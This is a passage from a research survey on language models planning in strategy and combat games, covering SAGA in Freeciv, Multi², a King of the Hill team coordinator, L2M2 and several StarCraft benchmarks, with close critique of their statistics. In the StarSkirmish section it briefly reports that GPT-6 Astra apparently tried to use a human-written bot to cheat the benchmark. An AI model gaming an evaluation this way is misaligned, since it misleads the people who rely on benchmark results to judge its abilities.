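| 5 | 40.8% |
| 10 | 57.7% |
| 20 | 63.4% |

Giving the models 20 turns instead of 10 raised the execution rate by less than six percentage points, so most of the plans unfinished at 10 turns were not just delayed. After 20 turns, the models had still not executed 27.5% of their commitments and had only partly executed another 18.3%.

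The score doesn't distinguish neglect from sensible replanning. One of the unexecuted commitments was "Found second city". If barbarians appear beside the settler, waiting is the right decision, yet the model loses credit for it. Another was "Check victory progress", which is much harder to excuse because the model can do it on any turn with a single call. Breaking the score down by type of commitment would help, because failures on tasks that no opponent can obstruct would be fairly clear cases of neglect.

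The diary may also affect the result. The harness requires a plan every turn, so some entries may only fill the field rather than guide the model's play. Nobody has compared games with and without the diary.

### Deciding what the planner reads

*SAGA* attributes the main weakness of such systems more to how they organise information than to how well the model reasons. Its system sends the planner some facts automatically and lets it request others.

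Each turn, ordinary code writes a short digest with totals for the empire, progress toward current goals, directions for expansion and warnings of threats. The planner reads the digest first and can then call three tools for details about cities, the army or technology. It writes separate plans for city production, garrisons, civilian units, the field army and the government. The six controllers turn the plans and goals into legal moves. The same language model performs all these roles under different prompts.

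SAGA gives the army and the cities separate orders to protect long-term investments. When a system writes one plan for everything, the plan tends to focus on any approaching army, and the cities stop building markets. In SAGA, the army's orders can change while the cities' orders stay the same. Research and diplomacy follow goals that the system reviews every six turns, or sooner if enemy units come within four tiles of a city, a city falls or a new opponent appears.

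The SAGA team played 150-turn games of Freeciv on one small map against two computer opponents. They rebuilt five earlier planners with the same controllers and language model, Doubao-Seed-1.8, and ran each system ten times. SAGA's average final score was 60.7. The next best were CoS, which keeps a running summary of the game, at 47.8, and HIMA, which merges proposals from several advisers, at 43.7. SAGA's leads over these two were not statistically significant (p = 0.064 and p = 0.096). Its firmest lead was in buildings, where it averaged 16.3 and no other system averaged more than 7.5.

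SAGA generated 27% fewer tokens than CoS but processed nearly twice as many input tokens, so its total token use was higher. Three of the weaker systems generated fewer tokens than SAGA.

The team also removed one part at a time:

| Version of SAGA | Score | Technologies | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.7 | 13.4 | 16.3 |
| Without map descriptions | 45.3 | 12.3 | 10.3 |
| Without tools for requesting details | 30.9 | 9.4 | 3.8 |
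| Without regular goals | 45.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

Removing the tools hurt performance the most. This is compatible with the Civilization VI games, in which models failed to request what they needed, because SAGA's planner starts from a digest that already includes the warnings. It can therefore use its requests to follow up on something it knows about. The test without map descriptions is harder to interpret because the team replaced them with raw game data, and the extra text may have caused some of the loss.

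SAGA's warnings would not necessarily have helped against France, because its emergency rules react to armies, lost cities and first meetings, but not to a rival's tourism. Whoever writes the digest has to decide in advance which dangers it should report.

The best evidence for the claim about information comes from replacing the language model. The team repeated the test with the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, using five games for each system:

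| Average final score | CoS | HIMA | SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 47.8 | 43.7 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.8 | 27.4 | 51.2 |

SAGA with the weak model scored slightly higher than CoS with the strong one. On average, moving from CoS to SAGA added about 18 points, and moving from the weak model to the strong one under those two systems added about 14. Both changes clearly matter a good deal, but the difference between them is too small to tell which matters more, given so few games on a single map.

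Another experiment suggests that the model itself limits performance. After each game, SAGA can write a review and carry the lessons into the next one. Over five games on a poor map, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 31 to 61 by the third game, then fell to 37 and 35. The reviews correctly diagnosed that it was building too many soldiers and neglecting research, but the planner didn't reliably act on the advice. The SAGA paper attributes this to the weak model's limits.

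People also wrote strategic advice into the prompts for SAGA's roles, and the team considers that advice essential. Human knowledge may therefore explain part of the system's lead, as it did with the NetHack skills.

### Goals that drift

Without regular goals, SAGA's planner abandoned research partway through and switched production before buildings were finished. In *Multi²*, Park and Kwon (2026) call this kind of failure objective drift, in which an agent gradually departs from its intended goal over a long series of actions. They attribute it partly to bad planning and partly to small execution errors, which accumulate until the agent is in a situation its plan didn't cover, so the executor has to learn to recover.

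Multi² consists of a planner that writes sub-goals and an executor that acts on them. Both use the same base language model, but each has its own adapter, a small set of additional trained weights. The planner learns by imitating example sub-goals. The executor learns by reinforcement learning, first from recorded attempts and then from its own attempts in the live environment. In the live stage, training minimises

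$$-\mathbb{E}\left[e^{A/\alpha}\log \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid o, g)\right] + \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}).$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $g$ the sub-goal and $a$ the action. The advantage $A$ estimates how much better the action is than what the policy would do on average. The first term makes good actions more likely, and a smaller $\alpha$ favours the best ones more strongly. The second term, scaled by the constant $\eta$, penalises the new policy for moving far from the one learned from recordings, which prevents sudden changes that would undo earlier training.

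Park and Kwon tested the system on science experiments in ScienceWorld, household tasks in ALFWorld and crafting in TextCraft, all of which are text environments. They used three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Multi² had the best result in 14 of 15 comparisons. With Llama-3.1 8B, it completed 35.6% of the crafting tasks, compared with 9.5% for Glider, an earlier system that also separates planner from executor but mainly updates the planner during live training. Glider did better on ScienceWorld tasks of an unfamiliar type, with 34.4% to Multi²'s 30.7% using Llama-3.1 8B.

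The ablations support training the planner and executor differently. When Park and Kwon swapped the methods, training the planner with reinforcement learning and the executor by imitation, the system did worst of all. When both were trained by imitation, its typical result was competitive, but it often failed badly.

Park and Kwon inferred drift from lower scores on longer tasks and from examples of agents repeating useless or invalid actions, rather than measuring it directly. Their environments have no rival players, so a crafting recipe that is right at the start is still right at the end. In Civilization, a player may need to drop a goal because of a neighbour's latest move. Multi² calls its planner again only when a sub-goal ends, so an executor trained to stick to its sub-goal could keep building a library while an army approaches, unless something like SAGA's alarm interrupts it.

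## Assigning trained skills to a team of two in a combat game

Multi² trained its executor in worlds without opponents. Hösch and colleagues at Electronic Arts and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology used trained executors in a shooting game, where two opponents try to kill them. About twice a second, a language model chooses which of four trained skills each member of a two-player team should use. This team easily beat a single policy trained on the whole game, but lost slightly more games than it won against opponents that followed hand-written rules.

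### The game and the four skills

In this version of King of the Hill, two teams of two fight over a circular zone that appears at a random place in the arena. The first team to occupy it for a total of eight seconds wins, and the game is a draw if neither team does so within 60 seconds. Health pickups restore full health. Killed players return to the game, but each death halves their team's accumulated time, so a team that loses a player after holding the zone for six seconds needs five more seconds to win instead of two.

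The four skills are Navigate, which moves toward the zone; Combat, which attacks visible enemies; Secure, which defends the zone from inside; and Retreat, which runs for a health pickup. Hösch and colleagues trained each skill as a separate policy, using reinforcement learning for 10 million steps in its own practice scene with simple scripted opponents. All four receive the same 20 numbers, such as the distance and angle to the zone, and control the same movements, jumps and shots. They behave differently because their training rewards differed. The last column of the table shows the rewards for the single policy that later served as a baseline.

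| Reward or penalty | Navigate | Combat | Secure | Retreat | Single policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting closer to the target | 0.1 | – | – | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Each step inside the zone | 0.01 | – | 0.05 | – | 0.02 |
| Killing an enemy | – | 3 | 3 | – | 3 |
| Collecting a health pickup | – | – | – | 10 | 1.5 |
| Firing a shot | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.005 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Winning the game | – | – | – | – | 10 |

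The Navigate skill, for example, receives ten times the Combat skill's penalty for each shot and no reward for a kill, so it learns to keep moving.

### One decision

The coordinator is Gemma 3 27B, an openly available model from Google. The harness sends it a description of both teammates about every half second. The policies act 12.5 times a second, so each makes about six moves before the next assignment.

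Hösch and colleagues reproduce one such description. The first agent is using Secure, has full health, and is standing in the zone with an enemy nearby. The second is using Combat just outside the zone, also with an enemy nearby, and has 53% health, which the harness labels MEDIUM. Both have a health pickup within reach. The team has made 60% of the progress it needs, and 80% of the time remains.

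The prompt tells the model when each skill applies. Secure is only for an agent inside the zone, and Combat is only for one that can see an enemy. Retreat is only for an agent outside the zone with critically low health and an available pickup. If one agent is securing the zone, the other should use Combat to defend its edge. The model must reply with only two numbers, without written reasoning. The paper doesn't include the model's reply to this description, but the rules suggest "3,2", which keeps the first agent on Secure and the second on Combat.

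Suppose the second agent's health then drops to 20%. The label changes to LOW, and the model can output "3,4" to send that agent to the pickup. This leaves the first agent to face both enemies alone, but if the second agent stayed and died, the team's progress would fall from 60% to 30%.

The model chooses only a skill, so unlike the plans in *SyncPlan* (2026), its output can't specify which enemy to attack or that one agent should wait for the other.

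### Three match-ups

The first opponent was a behaviour tree with these rules, in order of priority: retreat if health is low, defend if in or near the zone, attack if an enemy is visible, and otherwise move toward the zone. Its two agents shared a record of their roles, so when one secured the zone, the other protected it from outside. The second opponent was the single policy, trained end to end for 30 million steps. Each of its agents ran a copy of this policy, using only its own observations. Every pair of teams played 1,000 games.

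| Match-up | First team won | Second team won | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour tree v. model-led team | 51.5% | 46.4% | 2.1% |
| Model-led team v. single policy | 67.0% | 19.2% | 13.8% |
| Behaviour tree v. single policy | 72.2% | 16.8% | 11.0% |

The single policy lost most of its games even though it made 2.07 kills per death across all of them, compared with 0.90 for the model-led team and 0.41 for the behaviour tree. Kills don't win this game unless a player then stands in the zone for eight seconds. Hösch and colleagues take this result as a sign of how much coordination matters, but the people who later played against the policy described a simpler problem. They said its agents stayed back, shot from a distance and hardly ever entered the zone.

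The rewards may have encouraged this. If each step is one of the policy's decisions, holding the zone for the full eight seconds earns 100 × 0.02 = 2 points, less than the 3 points for one kill, and damage earns extra points. Winning is worth 10 points, but training discounts later rewards by 1% per step, so a win eight seconds away counts for only about 3.7. The second half of training was also against a simple team that walked to the zone and shot at visible enemies, so waiting and shooting them from a distance probably worked well.

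The single policy therefore doesn't represent reinforcement learning in general very well. Luo and colleagues still consider reinforcement learning effective where rewards and repeated play are available. The policy also had less information than the other two teams, since both the language model and the behaviour tree could use the state of the whole game. The behaviour tree beat the policy by an even wider margin than the language model did, so beating it doesn't require a language model.

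### "Statistically equivalent"

The abstract describes the model-led team's performance as "statistically equivalent" to the behaviour tree's, citing a p-value of 0.103. If the teams were equally strong, a gap of at least the observed 5.1 points would appear in about 10% of such experiments, which is too often to rule out chance by the usual 5% standard. But failing to find a difference does not show that there isn't one. Altman and Bland (1995) warned medical researchers against confusing the two in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, and Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, estimates that around half of scientific papers make this mistake.

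A confidence interval shows what the 1,000 games leave possible. With win rates of 0.515 and 0.464, the approximate 95% interval for the gap, in percentage points, is

$$5.1 \pm 1.96 \times 100\sqrt{\frac{0.515 + 0.464 - 0.051^2}{1000}} \approx 5.1 \pm 6.1,$$

or about −1 to +11. At one end, the model-led team is slightly better. At the other, the behaviour tree wins about 54.5% of games and the model-led team 43.4%, which most game developers would call a real difference. Most of the interval favours the behaviour tree.

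To claim that two results are equivalent, researchers first have to decide what range of gaps between them is too small to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the bounds of this range in advance. The researchers then run two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the true gap is above the upper bound and one against the possibility that it is below the lower bound. They can call the results equivalent only if they reject both possibilities. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, give a shortcut for testing at the 5% level, which is to check that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the bounds.

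Hösch and colleagues set no bounds for what counts as a negligible gap. The 90% interval for their gap runs from about 0 to 10.2 points, which falls outside bounds of ±5 points and narrowly outside ±10. Even someone who considers a 10-point gap negligible would need a few more games to show that the gap is that small.

So far, the model-led team is competitive with the behaviour tree and may be somewhat weaker. More games could show whether the two differ in strength. The behaviour tree's lead would have been statistically significant if the same percentages had come from 1,500 games. If the teams are equally strong, about 4,200 games would give a 90% chance of establishing equivalence within ±5 points. Either number seems feasible, since no game lasts longer than a minute.

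### Why the model didn't beat the rules

Hösch and colleagues suggest three possible reasons but tested none of them. The model receives the name of each agent's current skill but no record of the last few seconds, so an agent stuck behind a tree may look much like one making good progress. The model also sometimes switches skills before they have had time to work. Finally, a switch can leave a policy in a situation that didn't occur in its training, such as when Secure takes over from Combat while the agent faces away from the nearest enemy.

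They propose calling the model when something important happens instead of at fixed intervals. The NetHack skills of Cupiał and colleagues already work similarly, returning control to the model when they finish or when the character unexpectedly loses health.

Another proposal is to let the model add details to a skill, such as which enemy to engage. *Empowering LLMs with Parameterized Skills for Adversarial Long-Horizon Planning* (2025) tested this in MicroRTS, a small real-time strategy game. Qwen2-72B, with carefully chosen examples in its prompt, beat CoacAI, one of the strongest scripted players. But the game, model and opponents were all different, so the result doesn't show that more detailed skills would have closed the gap in King of the Hill.

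It is also unclear whether the match against the behaviour tree compared only the planners. The study reports that both teams use the same four skills, but it also describes the tree as having "rule-based controls". The two teams fought very differently. The behaviour tree typically fired 26 shots per game and hit with 96% of them, while the model-led team fired 81 and hit with 32%. Choosing Combat at different moments could hardly triple the accuracy of the same policy. More likely, the behaviour tree had its own scripted movement and aim. If so, either team could have had the better planner but been held back by worse movement and aim.

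The prompt also makes the model's own contribution uncertain. Hösch and colleagues say their system works "without manual rule engineering", but the prompt contains much of the behaviour tree in English, including the conditions for retreating and the division of labour around the zone. Writing these rules as sentences is easier for a designer than programming them, but people still supplied a good part of the strategy. The researchers didn't test other prompts, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

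The paper cites the model's varied choices as evidence of adaptive decisions. The model spent 36.2% of the time on Combat, compared with 24.0% for the behaviour tree, and its switches between skills were less predictable. However, a planner that picked skills at random would be even less predictable. Unlike a random planner, the model tended to choose Retreat at low health and Secure inside the zone, but the prompt includes rules for both. Matches against a random planner, and against a short script that follows the prompt's rules literally, would show how much the model adds.

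### What human players noticed

Fifteen people also played against all three teams and chose the one that felt most like competent human players. Nine (60%) chose the model-led team, five the single policy and one the behaviour tree. The study reports p = 0.027 for the difference from an even split, but these counts give about 0.04, which is still significant at the usual 0.05 level.

Much of this difference may come from how the agents moved. The model-led team and the single policy both use learned movement, and together they received 14 of the 15 votes. Players said the behaviour tree's agents stood still under fire, and several who chose the model-led team mentioned its jumping. The nine-to-five split between the two teams with learned movement could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.42). So the study gives fairly good evidence that people found the behaviour tree robotic, but little evidence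 that the language model made a team seem more human than learned movement alone.

Some comments do seem to reflect the model's assignments. One player noticed that one opponent usually stayed outside the zone while the other held it, as the prompt specifies. Another liked feeling that the agents "adapted their behavior to mine". The model can respond to the current position, but it could not have learned a player's habits because the prompt includes no record of earlier fighting. On a scale from 1 to 5, the model-led team averaged 2.8 for human-likeness, the highest of the three but below the neutral midpoint of 3.

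The results of these games were more favourable to the language model than its match against the behaviour tree:

| Opponent of the human team | Games won by the AI team |
|---|---|
| Model-led team | 25.6% |
| Behaviour tree | 13.3% |
| Single policy | 1.1% |

Each percentage is based on 90 games, so the model-led team won 23, the behaviour tree 12 and the single policy 1. The single policy was good at killing, but that barely helped against people who went for the zone. The model-led team won nearly twice as often as the behaviour tree, even though it had lost slightly more games than it won when the two played each other. The ranking may again depend on the opponent, perhaps because people can learn the tree's fixed habits and wait for its agents at the health pickup. But the 90 games came from only 15 people, and one weak player could account for several of the wins, so the lead over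 the behaviour tree is only suggestive.

### Setting destinations instead of choosing skills

In King of the Hill, the policies were trained without the language model. *L2M2* (Geng, Pateria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can also speed up the training of such policies. Its planner, Llama 3.1-8B, gives each agent on a team a nearby destination, and a learned policy moves the agent there. The agents earn rewards for progress toward these destinations as well as for the task itself. Dividing a distant goal into short trips makes it easier for a policy to learn which moves helped.

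In a simple two-dimensional world without obstacles, agents trained with the planner in *L2M2* reached their goal in 94.79% of trials after 200,000 training steps. Agents trained without a planner needed a million steps to reach 95.63%. *L2M2* claims to need less than 20% of the usual training samples mainly on the basis of this result, although 200,000 is exactly 20% of a million. In a harder task, where agents had to find their way through a gap in a wall, those trained with the planner succeeded in 8.75% of trials after 200,000 steps, and those trained without it succeeded in 6.25% after 1.5 million. The reduction in training steps was larger in this task, but both teams failed in more than 90% of trials. The step counts also exclude the computation needed to run the language model.

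In two further tests, four siege tanks in StarCraft II had to cross a large map with cliffs, ramps and dead ends. For these tests, Geng and colleagues combined the language model with policies they had already trained.

| Success rate | With set waypoints | Without waypoints |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as planner | 98.75% | 68.13% |
| Trained planner (HiSOMA) | 94.38% | 14.68% |
| Random choice among three set paths | 83.13% | – |
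| No planner | – | 0% |

Without waypoints, the language model did far better than the other planner, but its results varied widely between the five sets of trained policies, with a standard deviation of 25 points. The comparison with agents that had no planner is also uneven, because those agents learned from scratch on the task without waypoints, while the two planners used policies trained on the easier version on the same terrain.

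The harness made planning much easier by giving the model each agent's distance from the final target after each available move. In the world without obstacles, a one-line program that always picked the smallest distance might have done as well. That program would have trouble with the cliffs in StarCraft II, where the model usually guided the tanks through the open centre of the map, as an experienced player would. Geng and colleagues didn't include such a program among their baselines.

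The tanks were in a war game but had no enemies. They all shared one goal, and the terrain stayed the same, so a good destination remained good until they reached it. In King of the Hill, an assignment can become wrong within half a second because an enemy comes around a corner. The two studies also measured different benefits. Hösch and colleagues trained their four skills for 40 million steps before the language model made its first choice, and they didn't test whether the model could have reduced that number.

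## Commanding StarCraft live and writing a StarCraft program in advance

The coordinator in King of the Hill only had to pick a skill for each of two agents. In StarCraft, a player builds an economy from a handful of workers, raises an army and may fight several battles at once, in a game that often lasts 20 minutes or more. Language models have played it either by giving orders during the game or by writing a program beforehand that plays the whole game without them. Models that give orders live still play at a beginner's level. The best model-written programs, by GPT-6 Astra, win only 7% of their games against the three strongest programs written by people.

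### Economy, combat and the clock

In StarCraft: Brood War and its successor, StarCraft II, players choose one of three species, the human Terrans or the alien Protoss or Zerg. Players divide their tasks into macro and micro. Macro covers the economy and strategy, such as how many workers to train, which technology to research and when to attack. Micro is the fast control of individual units in a fight, such as pulling back a wounded soldier while the others keep shooting. An order to build a second base may still make sense a minute later, but an order to dodge can be useless after half a second.

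This division suits a planner with an executor below it, but the game keeps running while the planner generates its reply. Brood War updates 24 times a second, so if a model takes 17 seconds to reply, it misses about 400 updates. Workers keep mining during that time, but the money they bring in goes unspent, and an army that has walked into a trap stays there unless a script pulls it out.

*The World Won't Wait* (2026) measured the effect of thinking time by running games both paused and live. GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, beat a faster decision model named Jev in five of six types of game when the game paused while Sol responded. When the games kept running, Sol's average score was 1.51 and Jev's was 13.51. In *OmniGameArena* (2026), counting thinking time against the game clock reduced each player's actions per match from about 42 to about 18, and many matches ended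 in low-scoring draws.

### Three systems for StarCraft II

Most research on StarCraft II has avoided the problem of slow replies. Language-model agents typically pause the game until the model replies, as *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) points out. Win rates from paused games reflect the model's plans and the scripts that carry them out, but not the disadvantage of replying slowly.

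*Large Language Models Play StarCraft II*, by Ma, Mi and colleagues, introduced the first text version of the game for language models in 2024. Its harness, TextStarCraft II, describes the player's resources, units, buildings and research, and any visible enemies. It collects several descriptions before calling the model, which summarises them, assesses the situation and lists several commands for a queue. The commands are high-level, such as "Train 5 Probes" (Protoss workers) or "Attack enemy base". Python scripts decide exactly where buildings go and which enemies to target, so the model does no micromanagement.

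The game's built-in opponent has ten difficulty levels. At level 5, GPT-4 won 12 of 20 games, GPT-3.5 won 11 and Claude 2.1 won 3. All three used the same scripts, so the difference in wins between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 (p ≈ 0.008) probably comes from their commands.

However, a fairly crude strategy also did well. Ma and colleagues trained small open models on records of GPT-3.5's games, and although these models mostly mass-produced one kind of soldier, the Stalker, two of them won 8 and 9 of their 20 games. A fixed build order using the same scripts might have done about as well, but the study did not test one.

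One of the small models also played people, taking only 64 milliseconds per step. It beat a new player in all ten games, won five of ten against a Gold-level player (the third of seven ranks) and lost all 20 games against a Grandmaster and a professional. The paper rates the model as equal to Gold-level players, but that comparison is based on ten games against one person.

*Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) kept GPT-3.5 and the scripts but rewrote the prompt. The new prompt described two Protoss tactics, an early attack with cheap foot soldiers and a later one with heavy warships, and listed the buildings, technologies and timing for each. It also included an instruction to check whether a new base or gas plant was urgently needed and, if so, to put off nearly everything else.

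This system won 9 of 12 games against level 6, while the original method won none of 12. It also won 3 of 12 against level 7, known as Elite, the hardest opponent that doesn't cheat, though the 95% interval for that win rate is wide, from about 9% to 53%. Since the model and scripts were the same, the improvement at level 6 probably comes from the expert knowledge and priorities that people added.

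*Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (Ahn, Kim and Choi, 2025) got further with a system called HIMA, which the SAGA team later adapted for Freeciv. Three small models learned to imitate professional players, each from games with a different kind of army. Each model proposes what to build over the next three minutes and explains why. A planner, GPT-4o-mini, compares the proposals, resolves conflicts and produces a single plan. If it detects more than ten enemy units, it discards the plan and asks for new proposals.

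The table shows win rates as Protoss against Zerg. The computer has unfair advantages from level 8 upwards, beginning with extra vision.

| Opponent's level | Original method | Expert prompt | HIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (Harder) | 50% | 75% | 92% |
| 6 (Very Hard) | 0% | 75% | 84% |
| 7 (Elite) | – | 25% | 82% |
| 8 (Cheat Vision) | – | – | 68% |
| 9 (Cheat Money) | – | – | 20% |
| 10 (Cheat Insane) | – | – | 16% |

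HIMA used different models and additional training, so its lead doesn't come from the planner alone. Adding the planner to a single, larger imitation model raised wins at level 7 only from three to four in 20 games. The choice of advisers mattered far more. When Ahn and colleagues grouped the training games by opening moves instead of army type, the system won no games at that level.

Scripts still handled HIMA's attacks and scouting, which may explain why its results varied so much between species. Against Zerg at level 7, it won 82% of games as Protoss, 14% as Zerg and none as Terran. Ahn and colleagues attribute this order to how carefully each army must be controlled, with Terran armies needing the most care and Protoss armies the least. A shortage of examples can't explain the poor Zerg results, since the Zerg advisers had almost exactly as many as the Protoss ones. But each species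 also needs its own strategy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scripts.

HIMA also came much closer to playing in real time. In an average 20-minute game, its 11 rounds of model calls took 247 seconds in total. The original method's 636 calls took 7,695 seconds and the expert-prompt method's 468 took 4,867, both several times the length of the game. HIMA did best when it planned about three or four minutes ahead. With longer plans it reacted too slowly to threats, and with shorter ones it kept interrupting itself.

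### Live orders in Brood War

Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* pits coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI against each other in 171 matches. Each agent commands its own side, and the game keeps running while it decides what to do. The ten best systems each played 18 games, which fits a tournament in which 19 systems each met every other system once (19 × 18 / 2 = 171).

OpenAI's Astra model, running in the company's Codex agent at extra-high reasoning effort, won all 18 of its games. This gives a 95% interval of about 82% to 100% for its win rate, but only against similar opponents. Claude Fable was the best system from another company, with 15 wins and 3 losses.

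The ten best systems made between 8 and 26 actions a minute. A computer player could make several hundred, according to Kotaku Australia. Swerdlow concluded that no system played above beginner level. The systems had trouble building complex armies and defending against simple attacks. He thinks any beginner could beat them with a photon rush, which means building defensive cannons near the enemy's base early in the game, but he doesn't report any matches against beginners that would test this.

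Some of the trouble came from poor coordination among agents on the same side. Codex often created separate subagents for the economy, army production and army control, but they communicated little. The army control subagent sent each new unit to attack alone, unaware that the others were planning a larger force. When Swerdlow helped direct Codex, the subagents worked together much better and planned their attacks.

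Codex had more success with a simple trick. It often sent one worker across the map to attack the enemy's workers or buildings. The opposing agent might then spend dozens of seconds deciding how to respond while the rest of its side waited for orders.

### Thinking longer or acting sooner

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it replies. Two of OpenAI's models played Brood War at three settings:

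| Model and effort | Wins–losses | Actions per minute | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, extra high | 18–0 | 12.6 | $10.54 |
| Astra, medium | 16–2 | 17.2 | $15.11 |
| Astra, low | 14–4 | 25.7 | $21.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 11–7 | 8.0 | $3.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 13–5 | 10.1 | $5.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 12–6 | 18.1 | $9.23 |

Astra won more games when it thought longer, even though it acted only half as often. It also cost half as much per game, probably because it made fewer calls. GPT-5.6 Sol had its worst record at the extra-high setting. Swerdlow suggests that some models still treated the game as turn-based and fell behind while they were thinking, although newer models seemed to account better for the delay.

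The difference between Astra's best and worst settings could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.10), and Sol's three records are only two wins apart, so the sample can't show whether more effort helps one model and hurts the other.

In another game, GPT-6 Astra did worse at higher effort. *LOLPlay* (2026) gave models short tasks in League of Legends, a team battle game. At high effort, Astra took an average of 16.7 seconds per request and completed 16.7% of the tasks. At low effort, it took 7.5 seconds and completed 25.0%. Low effort also allowed 43.9 responses per attempt instead of 27.1, so the model had more chances to notice changes and adjust.

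The difference may exist because every opponent in Brood War Bench was also a slow language model. A 20-second pause does much less harm if the enemy is pausing too. Against a fast opponent, Astra's extra-high setting might lose its advantage. Playing the same systems against a scripted bot would test this.

Acting quickly isn't enough either. GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort made 23.8 actions a minute, nearly twice as many as the undefeated Astra, but won only half its games. In *LOLPlay*, DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash reached its 100-response limit far more often than it ran out of time, because many of its actions had no useful effect.

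In the most extreme case of inactivity in Brood War, Grok 4.6 issued six batches of commands in 43 minutes and never produced a combat unit. Thinking time doesn't seem to explain this, since the 11,138 reasoning tokens it generated would take less than four minutes at 50 tokens a second. The token count supports Swerdlow's description of such games as failures to keep observing and acting.

### One hour to write a program

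People have been writing programs to play Brood War for much longer than language models have. A yearly contest for these programs has run since 2010, according to MIT Technology Review's *An old fashioned AI has won a Starcraft shootout*. StarSkirmish uses some of these human-written programs as opponents for programs written by language models.

*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each model one hour to write a Protoss bot in C++. The model starts with a bot that only mines, the source code of three simple demonstration bots, and two code libraries, one for simulating combat and one for analysing maps. During the hour, it can compile its program, play practice games and read their records. Whatever is in the folder at the end becomes its entry. Web access is off, so a model can't download a finished bot. *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* (Lane, 2026)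 reported that GPT-6 Astra had tried to use a human-written bot.

Each model does this five times, producing five bots. Each bot then plays ten human-written bots and the three demonstration bots, facing each opponent six times on each of three maps, for a total of 234 games per bot and 1,170 per model. The model's score is the average win rate of its five bots.

GPT-6 Astra came first in version 0.2, clearly ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol, which cost just over a tenth as much per run. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 came next, with scores between 37 and 39. Beating the three demonstration bots every time would give a score of only 23, so all five models also won a fair number of games against human-written bots.

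They did far worse against the three strongest of these, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. Astra did best, winning 7% of its games against them, about 19 of 270. McPheeters attributes this partly to the one-hour limit, but also notes that real tournaments between human-written bots are considerably harder than these matches.

The scores from version 0.1, published three weeks earlier, use a different scale. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench*, calculated them from Elo ratings and rescaled the results so that the weakest demonstration bot scored 0 and Stardust scored 100. For example, if those two bots had expected win rates of 10% and 90%, a bot expected to win 30% of its games would score (30 − 10)/(90 − 10) × 100 = 25.

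Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were practically tied in version 0.1, but Astra was well ahead in version 0.2. Version 0.1 ran every model in the same harness at high effort, while version 0.2 used each company's own harness at the highest effort available. The opponents and scoring also changed, so nobody can tell which change separated the two models. The wider gap therefore doesn't show that Astra had improved or that it benefits more from extra reasoning.

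### Does practice against strong bots help?

The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest bots. Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon began playing them early in the hour, while their own bots were still losing. Three lower-scoring models, Muse Wonder Full, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, rarely or never played them.

Such practice could help because a bot that already beats weak opponents every time gains nothing more from playing them, while a loss to Stardust may reveal that it expands too late. The three leaders also started this practice before their bots were good, so they weren't just moving on to stronger opponents after beating everyone else.

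But the evidence is a line fitted through nine models, which chose their own opponents. A more capable model may both choose stronger opponents and write better code, and the better code alone could explain its score. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37 while practising almost entirely against weaker bots, so strong opponents aren't necessary for a fairly good result. To find out whether the practice causes the improvement, McPheeters could randomly assign the same model strong or weak practice opponents and compare the finished bots.

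Models practise against the same 13 bots that determine their score. A model can therefore tune its program to beat a particular bot, such as Stardust, and its score might rise without the program getting any better against unfamiliar opponents.

### What a strategy gains and loses as code

In Brood War, a program could make 24 decisions a second, while the best live agents made 8 to 26 actions a minute. A model that writes a program in advance can also test the whole strategy before the match and fix faults such as soldiers arriving one at a time, which a live agent usually discovers only after losing the soldiers.

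A program written in advance adapts less during the game. A live agent can in principle respond to a surprise that no rule covers, but the agents in Brood War Bench often froze when a single worker appeared in their base.

StarSkirmish is only a weak test of a program's ability to adapt. Every game is Protoss against Protoss on one of three known maps, and all the opponents are available for practice. A fairer test would add unfamiliar bots, the other two races and new maps after the hour is over.

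Revising the code between games seems to help. In LLM Skirmish, a contest between scripts written by models, each model could revise its strategy over five rounds after seeing earlier results. When the scripts from every round played each other, four of the five models had higher win rates with their last scripts than with their first. Claude Opus 4.5 improved the most. This works if the same opponents return, but the revision comes too late for the game in which an opponent first uses a new strategy.

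Stardust and the other leading bots are also programs, so playing through code isn't what keeps the models from winning. Their developers had far more than an hour to write them. The results don't show whether commanding live or writing a program in advance works better, because the live agents in Brood War Bench never played against the StarSkirmish programs. A direct comparison would have the same model command one side live against a program it wrote itself.

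Combining the two approaches may work better than using either alone. A program could control the units at full speed while the model monitors the game and, every minute or so, changes the program's priorities or rewrites part of it. The scripts that GPT-6 Astra wrote in Aggarwal and Welleck's live games give some reason to expect a benefit. In StarCraft, the model would also have to detect a failing plan before the army was destroyed.

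## One model planning for a whole team in Overcooked and Honor of Kings

A StarCraft planner that plans minutes ahead needs a way to detect when its plan is failing. *SyncPlan*, published in August 2026 by researchers from City University of Hong Kong, two other universities and Tencent, uses a small neural network for this. A language model writes orders for the whole team in a single call, a program carries them out, and the network triggers another call if the orders no longer fit the game.

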